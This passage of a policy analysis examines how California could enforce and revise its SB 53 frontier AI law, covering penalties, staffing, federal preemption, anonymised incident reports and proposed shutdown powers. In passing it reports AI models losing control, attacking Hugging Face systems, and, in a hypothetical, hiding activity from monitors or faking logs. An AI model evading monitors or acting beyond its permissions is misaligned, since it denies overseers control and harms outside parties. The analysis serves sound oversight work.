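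The Unfair Competition Law has a much lower limit. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 reported losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can also count the misleading statements a company made to the public, and those may number in the hundreds of thousands. California won about $302 million this way from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after an appeal court reduced the original award in 2022.

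SB 53's fines won't deter a company as large as OpenAI if it thinks skipping a test will get a model to market a week sooner. The prospect of a lawsuit might deter it, because executives would have to testify, internal messages could become public, and customers and investors would read about it. The money matters more to a company barely above the $500 million revenue threshold, since a $1 million fine is about 17 hours of its revenue and legal fees would add to that.

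All of this depends on the company believing that the state can bring a case and keep it going for years.

### How many cases the state could carry

The Department of Justice's request for staff to pursue illegal online gambling is a rough guide to how many cases the staff in its eight SB 53 positions could handle. It asked for two deputy attorneys general and a legal secretary. With consultants and expert witnesses, the three would cost $1.1 million a year and handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting three years.

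The table scales that expectation up to SB 53 in three ways. The department hasn't published how many of its eight positions are for lawyers, so the last row assumes that half are.

| Basis | Gambling | SB 53 | SB 53 cases at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 3 | 8 | 2.7–5.3 |
| Yearly cost | $1.1 million | $2.1 million | 1.9–3.8 |
| Lawyers | 2 | 4 (assumed) | 2–4 |

A reasonable estimate is that the team could handle two to four cases at a time. If each case takes three years, it could start about one new case a year. There are so few large frontier developers that this would be enough for each of them to take the threat of enforcement seriously.

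The comparison probably makes SB 53 cases look too easy. An investigator can download a gambling app and record how it works, but a frontier developer holds most of the evidence about its own tests. A large AI developer can also afford more lawyers than many gambling operators. The gambling figures are also forecasts from the department's budget request, not records of completed cases. However, some developers will settle early, and a case about a missing document should take much less than three years.

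The OpenAI suit suggests how much larger a major case can be. The complaint lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta. They probably don't all work on it full-time, and there is no public record of whether any of them hold SB 53 positions. If each spent half their time on it, the case would take the equivalent of four full-time lawyers, which is the entire SB 53 legal team assumed above. A case that size would leave the team no time for anything else unless the department moved people from other work.

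The state also can't expect penalties to cover its costs. By the department's figures, each gambling case would cost between $1.65 million and $3.3 million over three years. To break even, an SB 53 case that cost the same would have to involve at least two to four violations, each penalised at the maximum. Budget officials may notice this, but it isn't a good reason to avoid such cases, since their main purpose is to make companies comply.

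Attorney General Bonta went from announcing an investigation to filing a lawsuit in about two months, so the state can act quickly when a case is important enough. But with capacity for about one new case a year, he might reasonably decline to pursue a less prominent violation, such as a developer dropping a test it had promised without causing visible harm.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

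New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when an agency waits for complaints about less visible violations. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that screen candidates with automated tools to have the tools audited for bias, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

The New York State Comptroller examined the first two years of enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints. Auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, and three quarters of the calls went to the wrong place. They also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed and found at least 17 potential cases of noncompliance, where the department had found one.

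The small number of complaints was weak evidence of compliance, because job applicants often can't tell that software has rejected them, and those who did want to complain might never have reached the right office. The review of the 32 companies is more worrying because the department had already looked at the same companies and missed most of the potential violations.

California is in a better position than the city in some ways. It has a handful of large developers to watch instead of thousands of employers, and groups such as the Midas Project read what those developers publish. Its penalties are much larger than the city's, which start at $500. But its attorney general depends on complaints to learn of violations inside a company, as the city did. He could copy the auditors' method by choosing one or two promises from each developer's framework every year and asking for proof that the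 company kept them. That would take a few weeks of staff time and wouldn't require a complaint.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration could weaken enforcement by taking up the time of a state's lawyers or by making them doubt that the law will survive. Trump's December 2025 executive order told the US Department of Justice to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Department of Commerce to list state AI laws it considers burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them.

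An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. SB 53 stays enforceable unless a court blocks it, Congress overrides it or a federal agency issues a valid rule that displaces it. The Federal Communications Commission suggested such a rule in 2025, and California Attorney General Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing it, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Congress has repeatedly considered an override, including in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

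By March 2026, the California Department of Justice had already filed more than 50 lawsuits against the Trump administration, according to the Senate budget committee. The department spent $20.4 million on this work in 2024-25 and expected to need $34 million in 2025-26, about sixteen times what it gets each year for SB 53. With the $10 million that Newsom proposed to add, it would have $26.4 million for these lawsuits in 2026-27. If the workload stayed the same as in 2025-26, the department would have to find $7.6 million elsewhere.

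A federal suit against SB 53 wouldn't necessarily take lawyers away from enforcing it, because the department's Civil Law Division handles constitutional challenges and the SB 53 positions are in the Consumer Protection Section, which is in a different division. But the Civil Law Division would need help from the people who know the law best, and losing even one lawyer for a few months would noticeably reduce a small team's capacity.

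The more serious problem is that Bonta may be deterred from suing. A developer that he sued under SB 53 could argue that federal law overrides it, which might delay the case by a year or more even if the argument failed. If the argument succeeded, New York and Illinois would probably face the same challenge to their laws. Bonta therefore has good reason not to pursue a doubtful case like GPT-5.3-Codex and to wait for a strong first case, in which a developer has clearly broken an explicit promise.

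He also has reason to prefer general laws. The Unfair Competition Law applies to every kind of business, so a federal campaign against AI laws is less likely to affect it. Congress could still shield AI developers from general state laws, but that would be harder to defend to voters after the events of 2026.

The politics have shifted somewhat in the states' favour. Iowa's attorney general is leading a group from 15 states, including Texas, Alabama and Utah, seeking information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs. If those inquiries produce documents, California may get evidence that its own subpoenas didn't produce. The federal government would also find it awkward to argue that states should have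 no role in policing conduct that its own agency is investigating.

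## Publishing findings and revising the law

Bonta's complaint against OpenAI revealed more than 80 losses of control that the public hadn't known about. Lawmakers should learn about such problems from the agencies' yearly reports rather than from lawsuits. But the first reports aren't due until January 2027, and Newsom began revising the law in September 2026.

### The yearly reports

| Report | First due | What it covers | What it must leave out |
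|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | From 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents it has reviewed, anonymised and aggregated | Anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| California attorney general | From 1 January 2027 | Reports from AI companies' employees, anonymised and aggregated | The same, plus anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality |
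| California Department of Technology | By 1 January 2027 | Whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer | No listed exclusions |
| DFS office (New York) | From 1 January 2028 | Incidents, model safety and recommended changes to the act | Probably much the same as Cal OES, because New York's incident rules follow California's closely |

The Department of Technology must report on or before 1 January, but the reporting duties of Cal OES and the attorney general only begin on that date. Either office could claim to be on time even if it published in the summer, after committees had voted on most of the year's AI bills.

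Cal OES must also count only the incidents it has reviewed. If a staff shortage left half the reports unread, the agency's yearly total would be half as large, and lawmakers might conclude that AI had become safer.

The Department of Technology's list omits the definition of a critical safety incident, which caused the trouble in 2026. The department could presumably comment on that definition anyway, but no California agency is required to review it each year.

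Outsiders can at least check whether California agencies file the reports they owe the Legislature. The state keeps a public register that gives each report's due date, filing date and link. State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, the entry for the CalCompute plan, showed no filing in August 2026, more than four months before the plan was due. A blank entry in February 2027 would be more worrying because the deadline will have passed.

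### Anonymity with five developers

Anonymous statistics conceal identities well when they cover many people or companies. But there are only a few large frontier developers, and readers already know a lot about them.

Suppose there are five developers, A to E, and Cal OES reviews one incident in a year. In July, Developer A's model hid its activity from the company's monitors during an internal test of hacking ability. Suppose the public also knows that E doesn't use its models internally, D doesn't run hacking tests, and B and C ran theirs in the spring. The table shows which developers would still fit the description as Cal OES added each sentence to its report.

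| Sentence added to the report | Developers that still fit |
|---|---|
| Developers reported one critical safety incident. | A, B, C, D, E |
| It involved the internal use of a model. | A, B, C, D |
| It happened during a test of hacking ability. | A, B, C |
| It happened in July. | A |

The first sentence protects Developer A's identity but is almost useless to a lawmaker. The third is useful because a lawmaker could infer from it that the state should look at how companies run hacking tests, but only three companies could be the one described. B and C can each rule themselves out, which would leave each with two candidates, and the month identifies A.

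Other agencies withhold small counts. The federal agency that runs Medicare, for example, generally doesn't publish counts of patients between 1 and 10. If Cal OES followed that rule, it couldn't publish a count above zero until it had eleven incidents.

The first report may well list no incidents, since nobody is known to have reported a qualifying one. The state's official account of AI incidents in 2026 could then be a single sentence, even though the governor and the attorney general both treated such incidents as urgent that year.

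Cal OES could still make the report useful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have announced their own incidents, so Cal OES could use public information to discuss those by name and explain why it thinks each one fell outside the law. It could also ask a developer for permission to describe a reported incident in more detail. If an incident must stay confidential, SB 53 lets Cal OES send the full report to the Legislature, where a few members could read what the public version leaves out.

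Cal OES can also describe its own work without identifying anyone. It could publish figures that legislators would otherwise have to request, such as how long reports went unread. SB 53 doesn't require this, but these figures would be better evidence of whether the law is working than an incident count of zero or one.

The attorney general has a harder job, because a careless detail could identify an employee who gave a warning and end their career. If he wrote that an employee had reported a skipped test for biological weapons risk, the company might be able to narrow the source to the six people who could have known. He should probably publish little more than totals. When a warning leads to a lawsuit, the limits on the yearly report don't apply to his complaint, which can name the company and describe what it did.

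### The November recommendations

California's Executive Order N-9-26 asked the Government Operations Agency for recommendations on four subjects by 16 November. The agency appears to have met the deadline, since UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency story, gives that date for the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Newsom released the report two days later. The table compares the order with the recommendations, as UA.News, Governor of California and CalMatters describe them.

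| What the order asked about | What the agency recommended |
|---|---|
| Independent verifiers inside large developers' labs | Licensed verifiers who assess models continually and have sufficient access to them |
| Independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments | State baseline standards, which verifiers turn into testing procedures; regulators see the findings unredacted |
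| A "kill switch" for frontier models | Developers must show that they can shut a model down, and the state can order them to |
| A wider definition of critical safety incidents | Developers report more kinds of incident, within 48 hours |

The unredacted findings would be a real improvement on Illinois, where officials will see redacted copies of the audits.

The shutdown power is the largest change. Officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. UA.News reports that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed. Cal OES would investigate after every shutdown and update the state's safety guidance.

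The agency went beyond the order's four subjects. It recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which would close one of the gaps in SB 53. It also wants the state to be able to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page that calls for an immediate cap, quotes the agency: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The state would not use this power until automated research created a material risk of catastrophe.

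That sequence makes sense, because nobody in state government yet has figures on how much of their research the companies have automated. But someone has to decide when to use a reserve power. That person would have to follow the companies' disclosures closely enough to notice the risk growing, and be confident enough in their judgement to defend it in court.

### OpenAI's proposal

Three months earlier, on 21 August, OpenAI had published a request to amend SB 53 to make it stronger. It had announced a month before that its models had attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to make such a request and that it had once opposed the law.

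OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover frontier models while developers are still training or evaluating them. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defines as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity rules at every stage of a model's development.

The proposal would fix the most embarrassing gap by covering the Hugging Face intrusion without requiring anyone to have been hurt. The word "could" might also bring in some near misses. The proposal would bind OpenAI's competitors too, which matters to OpenAI because it complains of being singled out.

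But the definition fits the incident OpenAI had already disclosed rather closely. It requires harm to an outsider's data, so it would probably leave out a model that faked its activity logs but never left the company's network. It also would not cover the theft of a model's weights from the developer, or a model that helped someone design a pathogen. Newsom's order asked for "a range of loss-of-control incidents", a broader category that would let the state learn of dangerous behaviour before it reached anyone outside the company.

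### How many reports a wider definition would bring

The breadth of the definition matters a lot to an office with two SB 53 positions. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control gives a rough idea of how many reports there could be. The table assumes that 80 is a year's total and that there are five large developers. It allows 8 hours to read each report, question the developer and decide whom to tell, plus 40 hours for a closer look at one report in ten.

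| What developers have to report | Reports a year | Hours for Cal OES |
|---|---|---|
| Only incidents that threaten an outsider's data (assumed to be 8 per developer) | 40 | 480 |
| Every loss of control, if OpenAI has 80 and the others have 20 each | 160 | 1,920 |
| Every loss of control, if all five have 80 | 400 | 4,800 |

Two employees work about 3,600 hours a year. They could easily handle the workload under the narrow definition. The workload in the middle row would take more than half their time, and the workload in the last row would exceed their total hours even if they did nothing else.

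The state could reduce the load by setting different reporting deadlines for different incidents. A developer would report an incident within 48 hours if a model had reached an outsider's systems or was still out of control. Every three months, it would submit a table of incidents that it had already contained and that had affected nobody else. A generalist could do the first sorting, as with the risk summaries.

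Wider reporting would also make the yearly reports more informative. With 160 incidents, Cal OES could show whether agents were escaping more often, which safeguards had failed, and how long companies took to notice. Lawmakers would have real statistics, though Cal OES would still have to be careful if most of the incidents came from one company.

### The bills and the special session

Newsom wanted the Legislature to act before he left office. On 23 November he said that his administration had drafted legislation (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). He predicted that the next administration would finish the work, but "five, six months later" (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026).

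By the start of December a special session looked unlikely. The old Legislature's two-year session ended on 30 November, and all pending bills expired. The new Legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December to organise itself, then break until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Chris Micheli, an expert on the Legislature, gave that timetable in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) and expected the Legislature to leave AI until the new governor took office.

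Becerra has moved closer to Newsom's position. In September he wouldn't commit to Newsom's safety proposals (CalMatters, *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines*, 2026). By November he was promising to work quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026).

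Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. He didn't name them, but Wolffe points to two senators with their own proposals. Jerry McNerney wants to establish safety standards and require evaluations. Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish the amount and have it independently verified, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026).

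Becker's bill would give the state an unfamiliar accounting problem. Testing whether a model can hack a bank is safety research, but it may also help the company sell a security product. Someone would have to decide how much of the test's cost counts as safety research, and companies would have an incentive to count all of it.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in Congress, so he won't be in the state Legislature to defend the law or follow how agencies carry it out. He plans to introduce AI safety legislation in Congress.

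### Whether staff would come with the new duties

Published accounts of the recommendations describe many new duties but give no number of staff positions. The only funding source CalMatters lists is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies would pay auditors, and the proceeds would go to CalCompute, the public computing cluster. If five developers each paid auditors $10 million a year, a 5 percent surcharge would raise $2.5 million, about four times what Cal OES gets for SB 53. The agency evidently considered how to charge the industry, but the proposal would fund computing for researchers before funding the officials who have to act on the auditors' findings.

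Private verifiers would do much of the new testing, but the state can't delegate a shutdown order to them. Evidence that a shutdown is needed could arrive at any hour, and a mistaken order could cut off a service that hospitals and businesses depend on. Keeping one specialist on duty at all times takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time employees. At the $309,000 that California now budgets for each SB 53 position at Cal OES, they would cost about $1.5 million.

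An on-call rota would be cheaper and probably adequate. Cal OES already has a warning centre that takes emergency calls around the clock and could wake a specialist. The rota would still need three or four people who understood frontier models, because Michael Chen can't be on call every night, and it would need lawyers ready to defend an order in court the same day.

A state could also create a new regulator. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot initiative that would create a California AI Safety Commission, an independent state body with authority over frontier AI companies. Lawmakers could compare one commission's budget with its duties more easily than they can when the work is spread across Cal OES, the Government Operations Agency, the Department of Technology and the attorney general. But a commission would take a long time to set up and would compete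 with the existing agencies for the same few specialists.

Newsom said he would issue another executive order in the second week of December so that agencies could start administrative work before any bill passed. Writing job descriptions and choosing job classes early might save months. The order couldn't appropriate money, though. The state constitution requires the governor to propose a budget by 10 January, six days after Becerra takes office, so any funding he adds will probably have to wait for the revised budget in May.

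The delay that Newsom wanted to avoid could help agencies hire. A bill passed in the regular 2027 session would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028, six months after the new budget year begins, so agencies could recruit before their duties started. Wolffe reports that a special session would let a law take effect immediately. Under the state constitution, that ordinarily means the 91st day after the session ends, or sooner if two thirds of each house pass the bill as urgent. In either case, the duties could start before agencies had hired staff unless the bill included its own funding.

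Urgency still justifies moving faster on incident reporting, which needs few extra staff if "incident" is defined reasonably narrowly. The Legislature could pass the reporting requirement first and add the shutdown power once the state has the staff to administer it. It should also request a new cost estimate whenever an amendment moves work from one agency to another, since SB 53 went to its final vote without any estimate for Cal OES.
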